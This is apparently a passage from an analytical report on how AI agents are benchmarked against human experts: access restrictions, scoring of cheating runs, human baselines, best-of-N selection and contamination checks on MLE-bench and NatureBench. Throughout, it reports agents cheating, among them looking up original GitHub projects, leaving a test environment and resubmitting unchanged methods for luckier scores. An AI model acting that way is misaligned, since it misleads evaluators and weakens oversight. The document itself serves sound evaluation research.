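The corrections are too small to change how anyone would read the scores. But the developer's first check missed these cases despite full access to the transcripts, and the improved check may have missed others. Anthropic also treated its single-agent scores differently, marking the newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For Sonnet 4.6, this affected nine questions and lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

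### What each restriction prevents and costs

| Design | What it prevents | What can still leak | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Retrieval from the web and package servers | Version history, answer files, the grader | The agent can't read documentation or install missing software |
| List of allowed sites | Retrieval from the rest of the web | Answers on the allowed sites | The agent loses any useful site that the evaluator didn't think of |
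| List of blocked sites | Retrieval from known copies of the answers | Copies that the evaluator doesn't know about | Small, if the list is short |
| Date-limited search | Retrieval from pages correctly dated after the limit | Pages with missing or wrong dates | The agent loses recent documentation |
| Transcript review | Nothing during the run, but the evaluator can correct the score | Cases that the reviewer misses | None |

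A list of allowed sites works well only if the answers aren't on those sites. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Valyu found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions are based on PubMed articles.

The same problem could arise on BioMysteryBench, a benchmark from Anthropic that gives agents real biological data with the identifying details removed and asks them to recover those details by analysis. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranks models on it, giving them access only to package servers and the biological databases that the tasks require. If those databases include the original records, an agent might find the record instead of doing the analysis. Vals AI says it has seen no cheating, and it tells its judge, a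 language model, to flag any. But the judge works from the submitted answer, which may not show how the agent arrived at it.

Han and colleagues limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on two of the three benchmarks fell but stayed well above scores without search. The limit may have removed leaked answers, useful newer pages or both, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of leaked answers alone. Perplexity's filter relies on the date recorded for each page, so pages without one may get through. Site owners also update old pages without changing the date, which was a problem in earlier tests of forecasting models.

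For software tasks, the evaluator also has to decide how much of a project's history to keep. Cursor's stricter set-up removes all of it, which is safe but prevents the agent from checking when a bug first appeared, as programmers often do. Superconductor, another software company, keeps the history up to the task's starting point and deletes everything later. This is more realistic and still removes the fix, provided the deletion is complete. Evaluators also have to limit web access. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company cleaned up its local copies, agents looked for the original projects on GitHub.

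Allowing access to package servers is a compromise because they may carry the repaired version of the software. An evaluator can reduce this risk by supplying a copy of the packages frozen before the repair.

Transcript review is useful under any of these designs because it can reveal a route the evaluator didn't think to close. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combined transcript review with a list of blocked sites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and staff checked the ones it flagged and marked confirmed cases as wrong. A later check found three more, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On one medical benchmark, the detector used by Wang and colleagues caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified.

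Outsiders often can't do such a review because commercial research agents typically return a summary and a list of pages, without the full sequence of searches. Even an environment without network access needs logs, because isolation can fail. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation left their test environment.

### Scoring a run in which the agent cheated

Once a reviewer has found cheating, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 involve cheating. The score is 50% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes.

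This choice made a much larger difference in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
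|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, because they show where the model's success rate falls to half. METR classed every attempt at several of these tasks as cheating, so discarding the cheating left it with no data on whether the model would have solved them honestly.

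METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared. It also suspects that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie in the test.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the task within the rules, which suits a contest, where a person who copied the answer would normally lose the points. But it can understate ability, as the repeated BrowseComp questions showed. Discarding the attempts gives a fair estimate only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve without cheating, and it may well cheat more when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent passes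 the grader by any means. If the evaluator can close the leak, rerunning the affected tasks gives better evidence of ability than any of the three.

### What an access statement should contain

A usable statement about external access would give an outsider five kinds of information:

- **Network.** The sites the agent could reach or the addresses the evaluator blocked, plus any date limit. Anthropic's system card prints its whole list of blocked addresses for Humanity's Last Exam and explains how it matches them.
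- **Environment.** The exact version of the container image, how much project history it included, which package versions the agent could install, and whether any tests or reference answers were within reach. Two evaluators can both report a SWE-bench score when only one of them has removed the later commits.
- **Instructions.** The full prompt, including anything it forbids. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page links to its prompt, which tells the model not to modify the tests. Jain saw more attempts at cheating when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping, so this detail can affect the result.
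- **Review.** What counted as cheating, how many runs the evaluator reviewed, who or what reviewed them, and how many known cases the reviewer caught in a trial.
- **Scoring.** The number of flagged runs and the score under each treatment, including a second run with the leak closed if there was one.

An outsider also needs some of the logs to check the statement. Han and colleagues recommend releasing complete logs for open agents and summaries for commercial ones, but they warn that published logs can spread a benchmark's answers. An evaluator who wants to keep using the tasks could show the logs to an independent auditor first and publish them after retiring the benchmark.

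The statement should also say who could prevent publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review.

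## Whom the agent beat, and on what terms

Even if an agent outscores every human entrant without having seen any of the answers, its win can be weak evidence that it does the task better than skilled people, because the comparison may have been uneven.

### Who took part and how many tried

Evaluators choose very different people to represent "human performance". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits tests of everyday reasoning but would be useless for a programming contest final, because most adults would score zero and an agent that solved one problem would look superhuman.

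In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that evaluators usually test people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which documented small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different questions, and scores reported without any measure of uncertainty. Any of these faults can create an apparent win or hide a real one. For example, if the people answered harder questions than the model did, the gap between their scores may only reflect the difference in difficulty.

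Open contests attract more people, but many of them barely take part. AgentDS, a ten-day data-science competition in October 2025, received more than 400 registrations, but only 29 teams, with 80 members in total, made successful submissions, according to the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026).

Casual entrants matter most when a developer reports a percentile. In a contest with 1,000 teams, 800 of which submit one trial entry and leave, an agent that finishes behind 150 teams has beaten 85% of the field. If the 200 serious teams took the top 200 human places, the agent has beaten only 50 of them, or 25%. Casual entrants don't affect a claim to have beaten every team, since only the best entrant counts, but how much such a win shows still depends on whether the strongest people had a reason to enter.

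### Time, tools, practice and grading

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and external tools. The requirement for the same tools is awkward to apply when testing agents, because professionals now use AI tools themselves.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build and improve other agents for business tasks, let its human participants use Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and the benchmark's own agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks. This compares an agent working alone with a person using an AI assistant, which is realistic but doesn't measure what people can do unaided. With only two people per task, replacing either one could change who wins.

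If the answers need human judgement, the grading must also be fair. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for evaluators to disclose whether graders knew if an answer came from a person or a model. Grading by a language model can also be biased, since such graders have been found to favour answers from models of their own family.

Before accepting a comparison, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how the evaluator found them, what they were qualified in and what they stood to gain. The reader also needs to know the time limit, the tools allowed, any practice beforehand and the spread of the human scores. An average of 40% could come from ten specialists who each scored about 40%, or from four people who solved everything and six who gave up and scored zero.

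### One competition, three headlines

Epoch AI ran a competition at MIT in 2025 to find a human baseline for its FrontierMath problems. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject specialists formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions and could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Epoch AI compared them with OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on the benchmark. Whether the model beat the humans depends on which human score is used, even leaving aside the dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems.

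| Human comparator | Share of the 23 questions solved | Result for o4-mini-medium (22%, or five questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The average team | 19% | Ahead by less than one question |
| The top of the teams' usual range | 26%, or six questions | Behind by one question |
| All teams combined | About 35%, or eight questions | Behind by three questions |

The model beat the average team of mathematicians, but at least one team beat the model. The model was well behind the teams' combined score, which counts a question as solved if any team solved it, and it solved no question that all the teams missed.

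The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because the 16 advanced questions covered four fields and none of the eight teams had specialists in all four. But in the combined score, people get eight attempts at each question and the model gets one. Epoch concludes that the fair human score on these questions is between the two, around 20% to 30%, which puts the model roughly level with people. A sample of 23 questions is too small to support a finer ranking.

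Epoch also tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level questions than the competition had. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. An error that large makes the adjusted human scores unreliable too, as Epoch itself suspects.

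Epoch chose questions that needed less background or suited the participants, which helped the human teams, but the time limit hurt them. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours, or just under one person-hour per question, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question alone. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per question, and Epoch thinks people would have gained more than the model from extra time.

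The teams were also competing for prizes awarded on points, while Epoch compared them with the model by the number of questions solved. First place won $1,000, and teams earned two points for an advanced question, one for a general question and a bonus for each field with a correct answer. A team that wanted to win had reason to skip an easy one-point question and try a harder one, which could have lowered its count of solved questions.

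An agent's rank against the same opponents can depend on the statistic used. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on past AtCoder optimisation contests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of people by contest rating, but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. Its results varied more across contests than those of people with the same rating, so no single figure could describe both its good and bad contests.

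### The best of twenty attempts

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of beating the best human on any one run, and its developer runs it 20 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them lose is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one win is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Although the agent would lose 19 contests out of 20, it will more often than not appear to have beaten everyone if the developer reports its best run after seeing the scores.

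Letting an agent make several attempts can be fair, because human contestants also try several approaches and submit the one that looks best. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, treats picking the best of several attempts as one possible part of an agent's harness. However, the system must make the choice with information available during the contest, such as its own tests. If the developer chooses after seeing the final scores, the agent gets help that no human entrant gets.

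Choosing by the final score also selects for luck when the score is noisy. In July, METR (2026) published results from agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time varies a little between runs of the same program, so an agent's best time tends to improve with more attempts even if its program doesn't get faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress this way, but when METR measured their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point. The programs from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still faster, but by less than their original records had suggested.

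Measuring the winning entry again removes most of this luck and takes little work compared with the original search. The win may still be rare, so a reader also needs the average over all the runs.

### The contests nobody hears about

Selection can also happen between contests. Take an agent that is exactly as good as each of 11 serious rivals. It should win one contest in 12. If it enters eight contests, the chance that it wins at least one is

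1 − (11/12)⁸ ≈ 50%

After 20 contests, the chance of at least one win is 82%. A developer that announces only its wins can make an average contestant look like a champion without misreporting any score.

This can happen even if no developer hides anything. If eight companies each enter one such agent in a different contest, there is again an even chance that at least one wins, and the press is more likely to cover the winner than the other seven. Readers can correct for this when they have the full record of entries, as with Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, which won once after several lower placings. Announcing each entry publicly before the contest would be better still, because outsiders could then count the losses.

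The margin of victory also matters. A contestant no better than its rivals sometimes wins, but seldom by a wide margin, so repeated entry explains a narrow win better than a score far above second place.

### Problems that no expert solved

Some developers report that an agent solved problems that defeated human experts. How impressive this is depends on how many experts tried. If five experts fail at a problem, the share *p* of such experts who could solve it may still be large. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which five failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

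(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

So even when five experts fail, nearly half of all such experts could still be able to solve the problem. If only three experts tried and failed, the bound is 63%. To bring it below 5%, 59 experts would have to fail. These bounds assume that the experts are a random sample of the people the claim is about, which they rarely are.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a biology benchmark in which up to five specialists tried each question. In one type of question, the agent receives measurements of gene activity and has to work out which gene the experimenters disabled. For 76 of the 99 questions, at least one specialist found the answer. The company calls the other 23 "human-difficult". The 99 exclude four questions that turned out to be faulty.

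Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.4% of the human-solvable questions correctly, averaged over five attempts each, and 23.5% of the human-difficult ones. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 30% on the 23 difficult questions. Anthropic concludes that its recent models outperform panels of five experts on a meaningful fraction of these, but the panel scored zero on them by definition, so any correct answer beats it.

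The experts may have been capable of solving some of the 23 questions. If each of the five experts had a 30% chance of solving any given question, all five would fail on about 17 of the 99, and a second panel with the same chances would solve most of those. Real questions vary in difficulty, though, and some of the 23 may be nearly impossible for anyone. Each question's author had to show that the answer could be confirmed from the data, but confirming an answer is much easier than finding it.

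Over the whole benchmark of 99 questions, Opus 4.6's two scores combine to about 65%, while the panel as a group solved 77%. This comparison is unfair to the model because it sets the model's average attempt against the best of up to five people. It would also be unfair to the panel to count only the 23 questions that none of its members solved.

Opus 4.6 was also much less consistent on the difficult questions. Of the human-solvable questions it solved at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of five attempts and 9% right in only one or two. On the difficult set, both figures were 44%. These percentages imply that it solved only nine difficult questions, four reliably and four only once or twice, so one question could move either figure by about 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Mythos Preview carried out this analysis, and Anthropic's staff judged it sound.

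A model with a 20% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. If a developer lists every question the model solved at least once, the list will include many questions like this. A scientist who asks one of them once will usually get a wrong answer and may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

### How the time limit picks the winner

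An evaluator's choice of time limit can decide whether agents or humans win. In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks attempted by both agents and human experts. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours, but the experts outscored the agents two to one when given 32 hours.

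One explanation METR favours is that agents could find only certain kinds of improvement, and found those faster than people did but then ran out, while people kept making progress. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other research tasks, where agents made most of their gains early and levelled off after about nine hours. After that, they spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments.

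Newer models have weakened this pattern. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 experts and 20 models the same budgets on eight AI research tasks: 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, within 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Both the experts and the models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code.

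The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much processor time as Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The newer models also kept improving for longer. After the first 30 hours of processor time, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

Several of the terms favoured the human experts. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt was compared with the average of the model's runs. Each expert was also paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. However, the experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, though many of them would at work.

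The tasks probably helped the models, since each came with a fast, reliable score to aim at. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, along with the data and scores that the models normally used to check their progress. Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the fall could be chance. The experts did not repeat the tasks under those conditions, so nobody knows how much their scores would have fallen. The result for Opus 5.5 is good evidence of an advantage on research problems with a clear measure of success, but not of an advantage in choosing the problem or deciding what to measure.

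### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

In August 2026, Anthropic compared automated researchers with 28 human researchers on an AI safety problem, training small language models out of unwanted behaviours such as deception or flattery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the results. For each behaviour, several benchmarks measured what share of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score a method closed.

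The human researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The researchers could not see the result and try again. On the automated side, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They saw each method's score and could build on one another's code.

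The 28 people submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. If they worked at a steady pace, they had scored at least 20 methods by then.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. The 20% is the average of six human proposals, while the 85% comes from the best method in each automated run. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%, which would put that proposal at roughly 65% to 70%. The agents still had a clear lead, but comparing them with the average human proposal makes it look much larger.

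Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas. They also point out that the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 26 were attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers excluded these cases from the results.

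A method scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities. The lack of feedback probably hurt the people here too, because unlike the agents, they could not adjust a method that failed this check and try again. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check and improved on the untreated model.

Another experiment suggests that revision mattered more than the quality of the first idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas, one run per idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. If the human ideas had been much worse starting points, the first group should have scored lower, though the agents were free to abandon an idea that did not work. To learn whether agents are better researchers than people, Anthropic would have to give people the same 48 hours, processors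 and running scores.

### What a system can do at a given cost

One reply to all these complaints is that equal conditions don't matter to someone who only wants the work done. A company that needs a faster program doesn't care whether the agent made 20 attempts, as long as the total bill is lower than a programmer's. On this view, the right comparison is between what people and agents produce for the same money.

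The reply is strong because agents are often much cheaper. In the TasteVal experiment, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including processor time and salary. A developer could therefore pay for about 32 runs for the price of one expert attempt. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% of what people would on tasks at the limit of the models' ability, where they succeed about half the time. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, adds that for most tasks, an agent is either cheaper than a person or can't do the task at all.

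Anthropic's comparison also looks better on cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that one agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost up to $960, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. The experiment supports the claim that agents can find better methods than an expert's first idea, for less than the expert's fee, on problems with a clear score and quick experiments. However, the model fees exclude the cost of processors and the work of building the system and the benchmarks.

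METR argues that the comparison should include every cost. In its own speedrun tests, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only the model fees would have understated the total by a factor of three to ten. With all costs included, the agents beat people only up to a budget of at most about $3,000, and above that human effort gave the better return. That estimate rests on interviews with two contributors and a language model's judgement of how long each human improvement took, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

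The total cost should also include failed attempts. An agent that wins one contest in 12 needs 12 entries, on average, for each win. If a developer picks the best of 20 runs, the total should include the other 19 and the work of identifying the best one. That takes almost no effort in a contest with an automatic score. In research, an expert may need longer to check 20 plausible answers than to produce one.

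The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if the cost of the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, part of their apparent improvement comes from spending more on computing power. A developer's newest agent might then beat people who had beaten the previous agent, without offering better value than those people or that agent.

If all costs are counted, the reply works for claims of the form "this system can produce a result this good for this much money". It can justify repeated attempts and the use of far more computing power than a person could direct. It doesn't work for a claim that an agent is more skilled than the best people if those people had less time or no feedback. A low price also doesn't show that a problem is beyond human experts when only five of them tried it. The reply can't be used if a developer announces a win without disclosing the cost.

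## Agents scored against old leaderboards and published results

Kaggle keeps the final leaderboards of its contests online, so an evaluator can grade an agent's entry years later and look up the place it would have taken. When evaluators use a published paper instead, they compare the agent's score with a single score, the one the scientists reported.

### How MLE-bench rebuilds a contest

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 finished Kaggle contests. In a typical contest, entrants train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs of cassava leaves with the disease named, and submit its predictions for a test set whose labels Kaggle keeps hidden. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, started from 5,673 contests, dropped the ones that Kaggle vets less strictly and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They kept those that were relevant to current practice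 and whose grading they could reproduce.

Kaggle often withholds test labels even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues built a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. To check that the new test set resembled the original, they compared how Kaggle's example submission scored on both.

The benchmark then places the agent's score on the contest's private leaderboard, which is the final ranking, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 2,000 teams, bronze requires finishing in the top 200, silver in the top 100 and gold in the top 14. In a contest with 90 teams, 36th place is enough for bronze. A medal is usually a strong result, but even gold doesn't mean the agent beat every team. The benchmark's main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

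The agent may not look at other people's solutions, and it must train a separate model to make the predictions instead of filling them in from its own knowledge. The second rule matters because many of the test answers come from public data, which a language model may have seen. In early experiments, the base model of GPT-4 (the version before post-training) could continue the dataset of a well-known Kaggle contest about the Titanic when given its first few rows.

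Each run lasted up to 24 hours on a machine with one mid-range graphics processor. The best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE harness, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o in the same harness.

### What the contamination checks could detect

Chan and colleagues ran four checks and found no sign that leaks had inflated the scores. Two of the checks tested whether GPT-4o benefited from material in its training data.

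For the first, they took each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually the winners' accounts of their methods. They measured GPT-4o's familiarity with a contest as the average probability its base model assigned to each token of these texts. If memorizing the posts helped, GPT-4o should have scored better on contests with higher familiarity, but its scores did not correlate with familiarity.

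With only 75 contests, however, the 95% margin on a correlation near zero is about ±0.23, so the analysis could miss a modest effect. Average probability is also a poor sign that a model has read a text, for the same reason as in membership inference. And if GPT-4o had read the winners' posts for every contest, it might have gained about equally on all of them, which would produce no correlation.

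For the second check, they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove the contest's name, any mention of Kaggle and unnecessary text. A model that recognises a contest and recalls a memorised solution should do worse on the disguised version. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. If the reported errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points are standard errors, as elsewhere in the paper, the true drop could be as large as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The check changed only the descriptions, so a model might still have recognised a contest from its data files.

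These two experiments would probably have detected an agent that won most of its medals by reproducing memorized solutions, but they could easily have missed one that occasionally got help from a partly memorized write-up.

The other two checks looked at what the agents did. In one, the plagiarism detector Dolos compared each medal-winning program with the top 50 public notebooks from the same contest, and no program was more than 60% similar to any of them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to detect when an agent reuses a winner's strategy in new code.

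A language model, GPT-4o mini, also checked the logs and code behind every medal for predictions written by hand, calls to other language models and attempts to reach forbidden material. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as handwritten, but people reviewed the flagged cases and found that all of them were false alarms. These results show that the model was oversensitive, but they don't measure how many real violations it would miss.

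These findings don't settle whether contamination helps later models. Chan and colleagues copied the leaderboards between May and August 2024, after the contests had ended, so a model with a cutoff in 2025 or 2026 could have read about all of them. Later models may also gain more from what they have read. GPT-4o produced a valid submission in only 54.9% of attempts, and knowing the winning idea is little help to an agent that can't get its program to run, so the agent's weakness may partly explain why no effect was visible.

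The results may not carry over to other models of the same period. Chan and colleagues tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because Google's service repeatedly blocked its output as recitation. The filter may have reacted to standard code that appears in thousands of programs, so the blocks are weak evidence of a leak.

Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about future models and suggest adding new contests regularly. Outsiders can repeat three of the four checks on a new agent, but the familiarity check needs token probabilities from the base model.

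### Medal scores in 2026

Scores on MLE-bench have since risen steeply. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes Praxist, a system in which a group of agents works on a task in rounds, each building on the best-supported results of the last. Running mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Praxist won medals in 60 of the 75 contests (80%), 49 of them gold. The researchers also ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, and it won 55 medals (73.3%), 34 of them gold.

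The 80% is not comparable with o1-preview's 16.9%, because Li and colleagues reported, for each contest, the attempt with the highest official score among those that passed an integrity check. Choosing by the final score favours lucky attempts, and Praxist made a great many attempts, of which Li and colleagues rejected 90,423, or about 1,200 per contest. In the original study, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight runs.

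Later attempts inherit material from earlier ones, so when Li and colleagues found a contaminated attempt in their integrity check, they excluded every attempt from the same line of descent. In nine contests this removed the best attempt, and they substituted one from a clean line. The substitute earned a lower medal in two of those contests and no medal in two others, so without the check Praxist would have had 62 medals. But a check on attempts can't show whether the underlying model had learned the winners' methods in training.

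Praxist's lead over Claude Code is less clear than the medal count suggests. In the 70 contests where both have a score, Claude Code did better in 36, Praxist in 33, and they tied in one. Claude Code has no accepted score in the other five after the benchmark's screen for severe cheating. These count as contests without a medal, and Praxist leads by only five medals. Each system went through the benchmark only once, so chance could explain some of the difference. The gap in cost is much harder to attribute to chance, as Li and colleagues recorded about $3,054 in model fees for Praxist and $38,370 for Claude Code.

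They also do not compare their results with the public MLE-bench leaderboard, because its entries are averages over several runs under different conditions. They therefore do not claim the 80% as a record there.

Agents have clearly become much better at winning medals in these contests. Claude Code's 73.3% is more than twice what o1-preview reached with eight tries. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from better engineering and how much from having read more about these particular contests, and the checks on GPT-4o can't be used to find out.

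### Old contests, newer tools

Even an agent that has read nothing about a contest doesn't face the same conditions as the original entrants.

**The test set is different.** The medal thresholds come from people's scores on one set of examples, and the agent's score comes from another. In the cassava contest, Praxist won gold by classifying 90.21% of the photographs correctly, while Claude Code won silver with 90.10%. If the new test set holds about a tenth of the original 21,397 training images, the two agents were only two or three photographs apart. Setting aside a different random tenth would typically shift either score by about 0.6 percentage points, enough to change either agent's medal. In a contest on kidney images, the rebuilt test set has only three samples. Such errors should largely cancel out over 75 contests, but a claim about any one contest can depend on a few examples.

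Some of the contests date from 2013 or earlier, when entrants could not use techniques that are now standard in free software. Chan and colleagues mention this when they compare o1-preview, which won seven gold medals on average, with Kaggle's Grandmaster rank, which requires five. They also note that some of their contests did not originally award medals.

The AgentGA experiments on 16 old Kaggle contests suggest how large this advantage can be. Tan and colleagues included AutoGluon, a package that builds prediction models automatically without a language model, so it can't have been trained on the winners' posts. It still ranked above 57.9% of the human teams on average, about the same as the AIDE agent. Current software can therefore outrank most teams on those leaderboards without an agent, in part because many teams in an open contest make little effort. AgentGA's lead over AutoGluon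 is a better measure of what the agent adds. That lead was 13 points (95% interval about 3 to 26), and it could still include some recall.

**Agents and people had different amounts of time and different hardware, which sometimes favored the agents and sometimes the people.** People often had weeks or months for a contest, and Kaggle often let them submit up to five entries a day and see a score for each. The agents in the original study had 24 hours and a tool that checked only whether a submission was valid. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24.

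The agents had better hardware than the free GPU that Kaggle offers, although many entrants use their own machines. GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU (9.1%) as with two (10.2%). Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Praxist could run up to eight experiments at once, each on its own high-end H100 GPU, usually for up to 24 hours. That is up to 192 GPU-hours per contest, compared with 24 hours on a weaker GPU in the original study. A system that spreads its experiments over many GPUs probably gains far more from them than GPT-4o did.

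**A rank can hide the size of the difference.** Tan and colleagues avoid the problem of rebuilt test sets, because they submitted AgentGA's predictions to Kaggle, which scored them on the original data. They report the result as

exceeds % of human = 100 × (1 − *r*/*N*)

where *r* is the agent's rank and *N* the number of teams. They warn that when many teams have nearly the same score, a tiny improvement can cause a large jump in rank. In a contest with 3,000 teams, for example, an agent in 900th place exceeds 70% of them. If the 600 teams just above it are separated by a thousandth of a point, a slightly luckier run could put it in 300th place, and it would exceed 90%.

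Tan and colleagues also call their comparisons between systems descriptive. AgentGA's agents inherit files from earlier agents, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that this caused its lead. When every agent started from scratch, AgentGA still averaged 65.8%, compared with 71.1% for the full system.

A solution can rank high without being good. In a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, Praxist won gold with a score of 0.66, when guessing would score 0.5.

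A claim that an agent "beats most people on Kaggle" means little without a list of the contests. AIDE's developers reported that their agent beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of the MLE-bench contests, and concluded that the MLE-bench contests are harder.

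### Agents against published science

*NatureBench* (2026) scores agents against published scientific results instead of a leaderboard. Its developers, at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, began with about 5,500 papers published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. They kept papers that claimed the best known result on a prediction task, had public data and used a score that a program can compute. This left 90 tasks in fields such as protein biology and molecular design.

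In each task, the agent receives the data and a description of the problem, and has to find its own method. The developers took several measures to stop it from looking up the paper:

- They disabled web search.
- They removed the paper's name, its method and every file that the method had produced. To decide on each file, they asked whether someone using a completely different method would still need it.
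- They kept the correct answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach.
- After each run, a separate judge looked for shortcuts such as invented output.

Language-model agents did most of the work of preparing the tasks, and people confirmed the critical corrections.

The developers tested twelve models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks (16 of 90) and matched it on 47.8% (43 of 90). An agent counted as beating the published result only if it exceeded that score by a normalised margin of more than 0.1.

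The controls make it hard to look up the paper during the run, but they can't remove it from the model's memory. A model from 2026 may have been trained on all 90 papers, and an agent that analyses the data may recognise which paper it came from. The developers left out papers from before 2022 partly to limit contamination, but that offers little protection given the knowledge cutoffs of current models.

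Recall of the published method could explain the 43 matches more easily than the 16 wins. But other scientists may have improved on a 2022 result by 2024, and a model trained on the later paper could beat the earlier result by recalling the newer method. The agent would then have beaten the benchmark's published score without improving on the best result in the field.

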